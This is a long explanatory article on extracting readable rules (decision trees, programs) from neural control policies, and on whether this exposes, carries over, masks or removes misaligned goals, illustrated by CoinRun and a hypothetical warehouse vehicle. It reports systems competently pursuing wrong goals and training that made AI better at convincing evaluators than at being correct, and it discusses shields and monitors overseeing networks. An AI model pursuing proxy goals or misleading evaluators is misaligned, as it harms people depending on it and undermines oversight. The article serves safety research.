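# Does turning a learned policy into fixed, verifiable rules hide or expose misalignment?

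## Learned policies, rule sets and the ways misalignment can be hidden or exposed

Policy extraction converts a neural network that controls something into fixed rules that people can read and software can check, such as a decision tree, a short program or a lookup table. Engineers want these rules because the network itself is hard to inspect. It turns sensor readings into actions through many learned numbers, few of which mean anything alone. The rules could also help with safety by showing that the network has learned a wrong goal. But they may instead copy the fault in a form nobody notices, or lose it while the faulty network keeps running.

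A policy is a function from what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees has a one-line policy. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) write a policy as π : S → A, where S is the set of states the system can be in and A is the set of actions it can take.

In reinforcement learning, designers don't write the policy themselves but write a reward that gives each step a numerical score. Over many trials, a training algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that bring in more total reward. The policy is now usually a neural network, made up of layers of connected nodes, and training changes the numerical weights on the connections.

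A rule set is the tree, program or table that extraction produces. Researchers usually record what the network does in many situations and fit a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, to the record. Bastani and colleagues obtained trees of fewer than 1,000 nodes that played the video game Pong perfectly, given the positions of the ball and paddle rather than the raw picture. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports larger trees, with about 1,800 questions each when paths are limited to 15 questions and about 4,200 when the limit is 20.

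According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), some authors treat misalignment as a property of an agent's goals and others as a property of its behaviour. The behavioural definition is the workable one for rule sets, since a decision tree consists of thresholds and branches and it is odd to ask what it wants. Misalignment here therefore means behaviour that serves a goal other than the one the designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) similarly attributes a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, without requiring an inner representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it. A drawback of this definition is that a network and a rule set can behave alike on every input tested and still differ on others.

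### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system can learn a wrong goal because its reward was wrong, which is called goal misspecification. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system can also learn a wrong goal when its designers specify the goal perfectly. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen when some other goal happened to earn the same reward throughout training.

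The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on it with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. A program generated the levels, so the agents could not rely on memorising a route and had to learn to get past obstacles and enemies in general. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it competently. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

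The agents could still run and jump well, and the reward was correct. They appear to have learned to move right, which in training was equivalent to getting the coin and presumably easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agents were instead heading for the end wall, by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. Oddly, the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. So the policy and the critic had learned two different wrong goals. This matters for extraction because some methods use the network's value estimates as well as its actions.

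Goal misgeneralisation, as defined in that work, occurs when a policy earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward. In a capability failure, the policy stops working. Shah and colleagues show both in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner and received repeated penalties, although it could observe them. A stuck agent scores roughly zero, while the agent that competently followed the wrong partner scored much lower.

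More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that training which approximately maximises average reward permits a policy with the wrong goal whenever situations that distinguish that goal from the intended one are rare enough. In two of their three test environments, the failure persisted until such situations made up about 10% of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 training sequences and found that goals learned early persist through later training, and that training history is moderately predictive of what an agent will pursue in an unfamiliar environment.

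### A vehicle that brakes for vests

The rest of the argument uses a made-up example. A company uses reinforcement learning to train a warehouse vehicle to carry pallets and brake for people. The reward function is sound. It rewards deliveries and heavily penalizes the vehicle whenever it fails to stop for a person. Site rules require high-visibility vests, so everyone in training wears one, and the network learns to brake for vests, which works every time in training. In service, the vehicle stops for a vest on a coat hook but not for a visitor in a dark jacket.

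The cue in CoinRun was a position, whereas the vest is a visual cue. The closest experiment by Langosco and colleagues is a maze in which the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent followed colour rather than shape, although the reward hadn't settled which of the two the designers meant. The vehicle's training also leaves open whether the designers meant people or vests, because no training situation could tell them apart.

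The vehicle arguably has the right goal and a bad detector, and Langosco and colleagues say that failures of goal and failures of capability are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. The distinction makes no difference to the visitor, but for extraction it matters where the error occurs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that a self-driving car could use a neural network for perception and an extracted decision tree for path planning, so that auditors could verify why the car chose to brake. If the perception network mistook vests for people, the tree would contain "person ahead: brake" and look correct. The warehouse example therefore assumes a simpler arrangement, in which the policy receives separate readings for a human outline and a reflective vest, and the fault lies in how it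 uses them.

### What the rules are for

Suppose the company now extracts a decision tree from the vehicle's network. It could do three rather different things with it.

The engineers could delete the neural network and drive the vehicle with the tree. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built rules for this purpose on a live 5G mobile network testbed, where the rules "can directly replace the original neural controller". The rules earned 78% of the neural network's total reward when dividing radio capacity between services and 87% when handing phones over between cells. As these figures show, a replacement is a new policy. It resembles the old one and may be good enough or even safer, but what the engineers knew about the neural network's behaviour does not automatically hold for it.

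The company could also keep the network driving the vehicle and use the tree only to explain it. Lu and colleagues criticize the common explanation methods, which score how much each input mattered to a decision, for leaving the opaque model in control. An explanatory tree is far more informative than a list of scores, but it has the same limitation because the network still chooses all of the vehicle's actions.

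The company could instead keep training the network and extract a new tree after each round. Lu and colleagues' system continuously refits the rules to the network's latest behaviour as the network continues to explore and learn. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a tighter loop, in which an algorithm repeatedly improves a network and projects it into the space of programs. When training continues like this, a finding about the rules applies only to the version that was inspected. If an inspector approves the tree in March and the network picks up a new goal in April, the approval does not cover that goal.

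### Five outcomes

What can happen to the vehicle's fault on the way from network to rules comes down to five cases.

| Outcome | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | The rule set contains the misbehaviour and a check finds it | The tree brakes only when the vest reading is high. An engineer asks about visitors and stops the release. |
| Carried over | The rule set contains the misbehaviour and no check finds it | The tree has the same branch, but every test uses staff in vests. |
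| Removed | The rule set lacks the network's misbehaviour, and the rule set is what runs | The tree brakes for human outlines. It drives the vehicle, which stops for the visitor. |
| Masked | The rule set lacks the misbehaviour, but the network that has it still runs | The tree brakes for human outlines. It sits in the safety file while the network drives past the visitor. |
| Introduced | The rule set misbehaves where the network did not | The network brakes for a crouching worker in a vest. The tree, fitted to few such cases, drives on. |

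A tree copied from a network that brakes for vests could, by chance, end up braking for people, because the outline and the vest always appear together in the recorded data. A tree that tests for the outline reproduces the network's recorded actions exactly as well as one that tests for the vest, and the fitting algorithm may pick either. Extraction thus repeats the ambiguity that produced the network's fault.

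The same decision tree can remove misalignment or merely mask it, depending entirely on whether the tree controls the vehicle. If it does, the warehouse visitor is safe, though by luck. If the learned policy still controls the vehicle, the company is worse off than with no tree at all, because its safety file now clearly describes a vehicle that brakes for people, but the vehicle on the floor behaves differently.

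Whether turning a policy into rules exposes a wrong goal or carries it over depends on the checker. A person can find a wrong goal by reading the tree when it is small. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. Its readable tree showed that it had learned something narrower than the task, and moving the goal and the lava confirmed this. That tree was the trained policy itself, with no network behind it. Finding a wrong goal by reading gets much harder when a tree has thousands of branches. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can always trace the rules that led to an action in a deep extracted tree, but cannot carry out the tree's computation unaided.

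Software doesn't get tired checking thousands of branches, but it checks only the requirements people give it. If the requirement is "brake for every human outline within stopping distance", a verification tool will find that the tree doesn't brake for the visitor. If the requirement is "brake for every worker", with a worker defined as someone who complies with the site rules, the same tree passes, though the vehicle's behavior hasn't changed.

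Only extraction introduces new faults. Fitting the rules prioritises resemblance to the network over compliance with operating limits, so Lu and colleagues add a filter after the rules to correct forbidden actions. When a tree is used only to explain the network, an introduced fault harms nobody directly, but it leads engineers to look for a defect that the network does not have.

Whether extracting rules from a learned policy hides or exposes misalignment depends on which one runs, the network or the rules, and on who checks the rules and what they check them against.

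Whether misalignment is hidden or exposed can change at several stages on the way to a certified product. Engineers train the network and extract the rule set. They measure fidelity, the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the rule set and the network choose the same action. They try to prove that the rules satisfy a specification, the formal statement of required behaviour, and people read the rules for anything the specification left out. A tool then generates code from the rules, and a certification authority decides whether the evidence is sufficient to approve the product for service. At each stage, a case such as a visitor in a dark jacket may be a rare input, one so improbable under the sampling distribution that few or no samples contain it.

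## How rules are extracted from a neural policy

Engineers can extract rules from a neural network in four main ways, and a newer family of methods starts from a network built to resemble logic. These approaches differ in what engineers need to start and in what they can rely on in the finished rules without further testing.

| Route | What engineers need | What they get | What holds by construction |
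|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The network, a simulator and, for some methods, estimates of future reward | A decision tree | Nothing outside the sampled states, and only approximate agreement on those |
| Synthesis with a verifier | The network, equations for how the system moves, a list of unsafe states and a program template | A short program | The program never reaches a listed unsafe state |
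| Exact conversion | The weights of a suitable network | A tree, often enormous | The same output as the network on every input |
| Recovery from internals | The weights and the training data | A program | Nothing until the program passes a test |
| Logic-rule networks | A network made of soft AND and OR nodes | A logic program | Agreement with the network after rounding, though not before |

### Fitting a tree to recorded behaviour

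The simplest form of imitation, called behaviour cloning, fits a decision tree to a record of the network's own runs. A common fitting algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees). It finds the yes-or-no question, such as "is the obstacle nearer than two metres?", that best separates the recorded states by action. It splits the record by the answer and repeats the process on each part until the tree fits the record or reaches its size limit.

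Cloning a neural policy into a decision tree works well on easy tasks. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) cloned a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, and trees with just three nodes averaged 175.7 points out of 200.

On longer or less forgiving tasks, mistakes compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a copy that errs with probability ε on the states its teacher visits. Over a run of T steps, the copy's extra loss is guaranteed only to stay below T²ε, rather than near Tε, and on some tasks it does grow as fast as T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. Mistakes compound because they take the copy to states the teacher never visited. If the tree turns the warehouse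 vehicle slightly late, the vehicle ends up closer to the shelving than the network ever drove it. The record has no entry for that position, so the tree is likely to err again.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). It first fits a policy to the teacher's own runs, then runs that policy and labels each state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. It adds these labeled states to the dataset and fits a new policy to everything collected so far. After many rounds, it returns the policy that does best on validation data. In the original experiments, the teachers were a person playing a racing game and a planning program playing Super Mario Bros. A neural network is in some ways a better teacher, because it can label any number of unusual states with very little computation.

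DAgger has a better guarantee. The learner falls short of the teacher by roughly uTε, where ε is now the error on states the learner itself visits and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the shortfall if the teacher takes over afterwards. When the teacher can recover quickly, u is a small constant. When one mistake forfeits the rest of the run, as when the pole hits the ground, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears. The guarantee also assumes a type of fitting algorithm that, as Bastani and colleagues point out, doesn't exist for decision trees, so for trees DAgger is a sensible but unproven heuristic.

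### VIPER

VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues built on DAgger, is probably the best-known algorithm for extracting decision trees. It uses two quantities in addition to the network's actions. Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the system takes action a in state s and then follows the network. V(s) is the total if the network also chooses the first action. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset and make the network the current policy.
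2. Run the current policy for M episodes and record every state it visits.
3. Label each of those states with the action the network would choose there.
4. Add the labelled states to the dataset.
5. Draw a new dataset from the old one, picking each state with probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
6. Fit a tree to the new dataset with CART, and make this tree the current policy.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for N rounds and return the tree that does best in cross-validation.

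For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

VIPER adds step 5 to DAgger. The weight is the difference in expected total reward between the network's choice and the worst available action. In an empty aisle, drifting a little left or right hardly matters, so the difference is close to zero. When a worker is ahead, the worst action is to drive on, so the difference is large.

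Resampling makes trees smaller because a tree needs more nodes to be more accurate. DAgger treats all disagreements with the network alike, so CART adds branches to reproduce the network's arbitrary choices in empty aisles. Resampling leaves few such states in the data, so a branch that sorts them correctly barely improves the tree's accuracy on that data. To play Pong perfectly, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20 points out of 21, they needed 127 and 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think the weighting is the likely cause, and they also prove that a simple count of disagreements can favour the worse of two policies.

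Harder control problems still produce large trees. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot controlled by continuous forces, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with 4,189 for the network.

The weighting doesn't achieve much on its own. When Li and colleagues kept the weighting but sampled states only from the network's runs, the tree scored −7.6 at Pong, where a perfect score is 21. At cart-pole, a 63-node tree made the same way averaged 167.5, worse than plain cloning's 190.8. So a good part of VIPER's success comes from sampling states from the tree's own runs.

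That is a drawback if the purpose is to explain the network, because some of the states the tree reaches are ones the network would never meet, yet they influence how the tree splits. Li and colleagues' alternative samples only from the network. It also penalises each action by how much reward it loses relative to the network's policy, whereas VIPER only separates right actions from wrong ones. With trees of at most 80 nodes, both methods played Pong about equally well. But on a statistical measure of how far the tree's visited states differ from the network's, VIPER scored 0.3445 and the alternative 0.0871. A VIPER tree can evidently play as well as the network while playing rather differently.

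### What a wrong goal does to the extraction

VIPER computes its weights from the network's own value estimates, so if the network has learned a wrong goal, that goal also determines which states get large weights. Suppose the warehouse network's value estimates, like its actions, depend on vests. A state with a vest on a coat hook then gets a large weight, because the estimates predict a heavy penalty for driving on. A state with a visitor in a dark jacket gets a weight near zero, so step 5 will almost never pick it, even if step 2 records it. The tree will therefore copy the vest rule closely, but its behavior around visitors without vests will be largely accidental.

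When a network doesn't provide Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability it gives each action, so the weight measures confidence. If the network brakes with probability 0.98 and gives its least likely action 0.01, the weight is ln(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. If its three actions have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the weight is about 0.29, so the first state turns up about sixteen times as often. This version may be better for finding a wrong goal. If the sample includes a state where the network drives past the visitor with 98% confidence, that state gets a high weight, and the tree will probably copy the fault where somebody can find it.

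This all follows from the formula, not from an experiment, since the networks that Bastani and colleagues used for Pong and cart-pole played as intended. If the actions and the value estimates went wrong in different ways, as they did in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, the labels and the weights would reflect different wrong goals.

Engineers also choose the tree's inputs, which can differ from the network's. The Pong tree, for example, used seven numbers computed from the images that its network took as input. Bastani and colleagues reasonably consider this acceptable for safety-critical systems, where verification usually needs such numbers anyway. But suppose an engineer at the warehouse gives the tree the human-outline reading and leaves out the vest reading as irrelevant. The tree cannot represent the rule "brake for vests", so it will learn to brake for outlines instead. If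 the network stays in control of the vehicle, the tree will mask the network's fault.

The choice of algorithm can also affect how the rules seem to explain the network's decisions. Li and colleagues extracted two trees from a network that plays a commercial fighting game, one by cloning and one by their own method, and both scored within about seven points of the network's 194. In the cloned tree, the decision to attack depended mostly on basic information such as distance, while in the other it depended on which combination of blows was under way. Li and colleagues find the second account more reasonable, because chaining blows is the best strategy in the game. They may be right, but if the network had learned a wrong goal, the reasonable account would be false.

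### Searching for a program that a verifier accepts

With imitation, safety has to be checked after the rules are extracted. The method in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) checks it during extraction. This method needs more information at the start: equations for how the system moves, the states it can start from, the states it must never enter, and a template for the program. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, the template is a weighted sum of its angle and angular speed, with the two weights left blank.

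The algorithm fills in the blanks by random search. It runs the candidate program, compares its actions with the network's, and adjusts the weights to bring them closer, with a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. Then a solver looks for a proof that the program can never reach an unsafe state from the permitted starting states. If it finds none, the algorithm halves the region of starting states and tries again. Once a proof succeeds, the algorithm stores the program with the region the proof covers, picks a starting state outside that region, and begins again. The result is a list of small programs joined by "if" conditions. For one version of the pendulum, the program was a single formula with weights of −12.05 and −5.87, and for a version with tighter limits it had three branches. The search could in principle run forever, but it finished on all 15 control tasks in the study.

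Resemblance to the network is secondary here. It guides the search, and seems to help. Zhu and colleagues failed when they tried to train a simple formula for the pendulum directly, with a strict limit on its force, but they quickly found one with the network as a guide. The method guarantees only that the finished program avoids the listed states.

Zhu and colleagues then keep the network running under what they call a shield. At each step, a monitor predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies inside the region the proof covers, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program acts instead. In 1,000 simulated runs of the pendulum with tighter limits, the network alone failed 60 times. With the shield it never failed, and the program stepped in only 65 times. They keep the network for its performance, since the program alone took longer to settle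 the system in all 15 tasks, and nearly three times as long at cart-pole.

Zhu and colleagues say that a proof about the program doesn't carry over to the network, which may do things the program doesn't. The shield blocks those actions only when they lead out of the proven region. If the warehouse company lists collisions with shelving as unsafe but forgets people without vests, the shield will prevent those collisions but won't stop the network from driving past the visitor. If the company lists every human outline, the vehicle stops in time, but the network is no better than before, so its misalignment is somewhere between removed and masked.

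A shield may have to overrule a network often. Zhu and colleagues took a network trained to keep a car on a road and added an obstacle that it had never had to avoid. The network alone failed 203 times, and a new shield, which took under seven minutes to build, overruled it 108,320 times. A log of such interventions could be quite good evidence that something is wrong with a network, but it would need some filtering. In the main experiments, about a quarter of the interventions in the task with the most interventions prevented nothing unsafe.

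### Rewriting the network as a tree

Some networks can be turned into rules without approximation. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of its inputs. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) uses this to turn a network into a tree.

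Each node in the tree tests whether one particular unit is on, so a path from top to bottom determines which units are on and which are off. The path ends in the weighted sum that applies in that case. Orfanos and Lelis work through an example network with two inputs and three hidden units. For the inputs 0.5 and −0.5, only the third unit is on, with a value of 1.75, and the network multiplies this by 1.2 and adds 1.4 to get 3.5. The matching path in the tree ends in the formula 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84, which also gives 3.5. Orfanos and Lelis prove that the tree and the network agree on every possible input.

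The tree matches the network perfectly on any distribution, so it has all of the network's faults and no new ones. A wrong goal in the network is therefore either exposed or carried over.

The difficulty is the size of the tree. A network with n units gives a tree n questions deep, and each extra unit can double the number of paths. A network with 32 units can give about 4.3 billion paths. Most of the networks that Zhu and colleagues used had 440 hidden units, for which the maximum number of paths has 133 digits.

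Most of those paths are never used in practice, so Orfanos and Lelis prune the ones that the network doesn't use while it runs. For eight control tasks and networks of 32 units, they report estimated depths after pruning of between 7.6 and 12.3, which correspond to roughly 190 paths for a simulated swimmer and 5,000 for a two-legged walker. The half-cheetah tree had about 2,000 paths, or 4,000 nodes. VIPER's tree had more nodes, at 9,757, but it was extracted from a different network. Each path in the pruned tree also ends in a set of formulas, where a simpler tree would have fixed numbers.

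Pruning gives up the guarantee in the cases where a wrong goal is likely to appear. If everyone in the simulator wears a vest, a path that only a visitor without a vest would trigger is never used, so pruning removes it along with the billions of others. The pruned tree matches the network on everything that happened in the test runs, but it doesn't show what the network would do about that visitor.

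The alternative is to train a network small enough to convert whole. Orfanos and Lelis trained policies whose trees were only six questions deep, and on a simulated walker these earned 4,797 points, against 771 for VIPER trees of the same depth. Most of that gap comes from the formulas at the ends of the paths, since a version of VIPER that also had formulas there earned 4,600. On a one-legged hopper, the small networks clearly outscored both versions of VIPER. For a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, a network with a single hidden unit was enough. After some tidying by hand, its policy is to accelerate left if the car is moving left and to accelerate right otherwise.

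Most trees of this kind will be harder to read than the example, because each question uses a weighted sum of all the inputs. A question in the warehouse tree might instead be whether 0.7 times the vest reading plus 0.2 times the outline reading minus 0.1 times the speed exceeds some threshold. Orfanos and Lelis assume that such trees are interpretable but did not test whether people can interpret them.

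### Recovering the algorithm inside

All of these methods record what the network does or rewrite how it calculates. A more ambitious approach is to work out the algorithm the network has learned and write it as a program. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory from step to step.

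The MIPS system first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then records the network's memory states on the training examples. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits, the digit to output and the digit to carry. MIPS replaces the clusters with bits or whole numbers, tabulates how each state leads to the next, searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table, and outputs a Python program.

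MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, could not. That comparison is now mostly of historical interest. The failures matter more, because Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly. On the 30 tasks MIPS failed, a network had learned a correct algorithm and MIPS couldn't extract it. The tasks were also exercises on short lists of numbers, far simpler than driving a vehicle.

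Work on large models has since moved away from this goal. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. It changed its priorities because monitors that only read what a model writes may catch less as more of its reasoning goes unwritten, and because investigators increasingly need to find out why models have misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". A full account may still be possible for controllers with a few dozen units, which neither team was studying. But since both teams now have other priorities, a full account of a large network can't be counted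 on soon.

### Networks built to become rules

Another option is to make the network resemble rules from the start. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) uses a network whose units behave like soft versions of AND and OR. Engineers can train it directly or have it imitate another network. They then remove connections that make no difference, round each remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6, and read off logical rules. In a corridor with doors, one resulting rule amounts to "if there is a closed door one step ahead, open it".

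After rounding, the translation between network and rules is exact in both directions. Baugh and colleagues edited the corridor rules for a changed task, converted them back into a network, and, without retraining, got a policy that finished in the fewest possible steps. If the company runs the rounded network, the rules omit nothing about how it chooses actions.

Rounding can change the policy because it makes strong and weak reasons count the same. In one case, the rules called for both the correct action and one that the network had clearly rejected. In blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. In a taxi simulation with 300 possible starting positions, the processed policies failed to finish within the step limit from an average of 3.3 of them. Baugh and colleagues attribute these failures to errors in the processing. If so, the processing introduced misbehaviour, and a test on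 a few dozen random starts could easily miss it.

### Exactness, size and range

It is hard to extract rules that are both exact and small using a method that works on a wide range of policies. Exact conversion works only on certain types of network, and it produces a small tree only if the network is small. Imitation works on any network that engineers can run and query, and it can reduce a policy to a few hundred nodes, but the result only approximately matches the network. Synthesis with a verifier produces short programs that are proven safe, but only for systems whose equations of motion are known and whose dangers someone has listed.

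How a method saves space strongly affects whether its rules reveal a wrong goal. Sampling leaves out states that didn't come up, pruning cuts paths that the network didn't use, and VIPER's weights reduce the share of states where the network's values predict little difference between actions. Any of these steps could remove the visitor in the dark jacket, and the finished tree would still agree with the network on nearly every recorded state.

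## Measuring fidelity, and why rare inputs escape it

Once engineers have extracted a tree, they usually measure its fidelity to the network. If π is the network's policy, T is the tree and D is the distribution the states come from, then

F_D(T, π) = Pr[T(s) = π(s)], with s drawn from D.

In practice, engineers draw n held-out states from D, count the matches and divide by n. For example, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* uses 20,000 such states.

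The fidelity score depends on D as much as on the tree. The warehouse vehicle spends most of a night shift in empty aisles, so a tree that never brakes would score close to 100% on states from that shift. Something similar happened in *ReShap* (2026), which measures how well three simple stand-ins match networks that play Atari games. In two of the games, one type of network took the same action throughout its recorded runs, so a rule that always takes that action has perfect fidelity on those runs.

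### A measure from the 1990s

Fidelity as a measure comes from work on neural networks that classify inputs. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed judging extracted rules by four criteria: fidelity to the network, accuracy on the task, consistency between training sessions, and comprehensibility. Around the same time, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a network, and reported fidelities from 85.7% on recognising stretches of DNA to 95.9% on congressional voting records. On heart disease data, the tree gave the same diagnosis as the network for 94.1% of patients. The network was right for 84.5% of all patients and the tree for 81.8%.

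The definition has hardly changed since, and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) still uses the plain percentage of matching actions. However, that percentage can vary greatly depending on what counts as a match. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 leaves agreed with the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, but agreement rose to 99.9% when a match within the top three was enough.

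Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that two of the four criteria, accuracy and fidelity, conflict. When the network gets a test case wrong, rules that copy the error lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Zhou advises choosing between the criteria according to the rules' purpose. Rules that will replace the network should be accurate, and their fidelity is irrelevant. Rules that explain the network should be faithful, and they should not be more accurate than the network, because they would then fail to show how it works. A tree that brakes for the visitor in the dark jacket corrects the warehouse network's error, so it would be a better replacement for the network but a worse explanation of it.

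A stand-in can also have high fidelity without capturing what the network is good at. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear formulas to networks that predict numbers. Some formulas matched their network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the data.

Policies complicate the measure further, because each action affects which states come next. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, notes that engineers could measure fidelity on the states the network visits, on the states the tree visits when it is in control, or on states someone has picked as interesting. These measurements generally differ. The network's own states are the obvious choice for an explanation, but if the network rarely meets a visitor, the test will rarely include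 one. Hand-picked states would fix this only if someone already thought to include visitors.

### One visitor in 100,000 states

Suppose the warehouse simulator does include visitors, but a person without a vest appears in only 1 state in 100,000. If the engineers record 100,000 states, the chance that none of them includes such a person is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37%.

That estimate is optimistic because it treats every state as a separate draw, when a visitor stays in view for many states in a row. If each encounter lasts 20 states, the same overall rate means one encounter per 2 million states, and a record of 100,000 states will contain no visitors about 95% of the time.

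If the record has no visitors and no vests on coat hooks, "vest ahead" and "person ahead" split it into the same two groups, so CART, the fitting algorithm, gives both questions the same score. Li and colleagues warn of another kind of tie, in which every candidate question scores zero and the choice between them is arbitrary, and they avoid it with a finer scoring formula. No formula can break the tie here, because the vest and outline readings are identical throughout the data. The choice may depend on which reading is listed first.

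If the tree tests for the vest, it has the network's fault, which is then either exposed or carried over. If it tests for the outline, the fault is either removed or masked. The same tie can also introduce a fault that the network didn't have, as when the network correctly learned to brake for people but the tree tests for vests.

Measured fidelity is 100% in all of these cases, and a larger sample wouldn't make it much easier to interpret. True fidelity on this distribution is 99.999% when the tree and the network differ only over visitors, which looks excellent, and 100% when the tree copies the fault exactly.

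A single recorded visitor would break the tie. Because the network drove on past the visitor, the vest question would sort every state correctly and the outline question would get one wrong. CART would then pick the vest question, and the fault would at least be in the tree, where someone could find it.

Faults that are exceptions to a sound rule need more samples. Suppose the network brakes for visitors in bright aisles but not in dim ones, and the record contains 40 states with a visitor in a bright aisle and 3 with a visitor in a dim one. CART splits on the outline first, because that split gets only the 3 dim states wrong. To copy the fault, the tree would need a separate leaf for those 3 states, where a leaf is an end point that specifies an action. But engineers commonly set a minimum leaf size, say five states, to keep the tree small and stop it from memorising noise. The 3 states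 therefore stay in a leaf with thousands of states in which the network braked. The majority determines the leaf's action, so the tree brakes for everyone and omits the fault, even though the record contained it.

If 1 state in 100,000 has a visitor in a dim aisle, a record of 100,000 independent states has only about a 0.4% chance of containing at least five such states. The engineers need about 915,000 states to raise that chance to 95%. VIPER's resampling can meet the minimum leaf size by duplicating a state, but only if the network's value estimates predict a large loss from the worst action in that state.

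### What a clean test allows

Suppose the tree and the network agree on all 20,000 test states. If the true rate of disagreement is p and the states are independent, the chance of full agreement is (1 − p)^20,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.00015, so engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.00015 per state.

The general form is the rule of three. After n trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its probability is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality after a series of operations without a death. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large n when trials are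 independent.

Even a disagreement rate of 0.00015 adds up because a policy acts many times. A 200-step episode would contain 0.03 disagreements on average, so up to 3% of episodes could contain one. A vehicle that runs 1,000 such episodes a day could depart from the network's behaviour about 30 times a day without contradicting the test. Most extracted trees show some disagreements even in testing. At 99% fidelity, a 200-step episode contains two disagreements on average.

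The independence assumption is doubtful here too, since 20,000 states might come from only 100 episodes. If engineers count whole episodes as the trials, the rule gives 3/100, the same 3% of episodes. So the limit per episode still holds, but the limit per state doesn't, because a bad episode could be full of disagreements.

Aviation requirements are far stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the usual requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours. By the paper's calculation, a system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in 10 hours, so each input can have a failure probability of at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ if the total is to stay at 10⁻⁹. The upper limit established by 20,000 clean comparisons is about 54 billion times higher.

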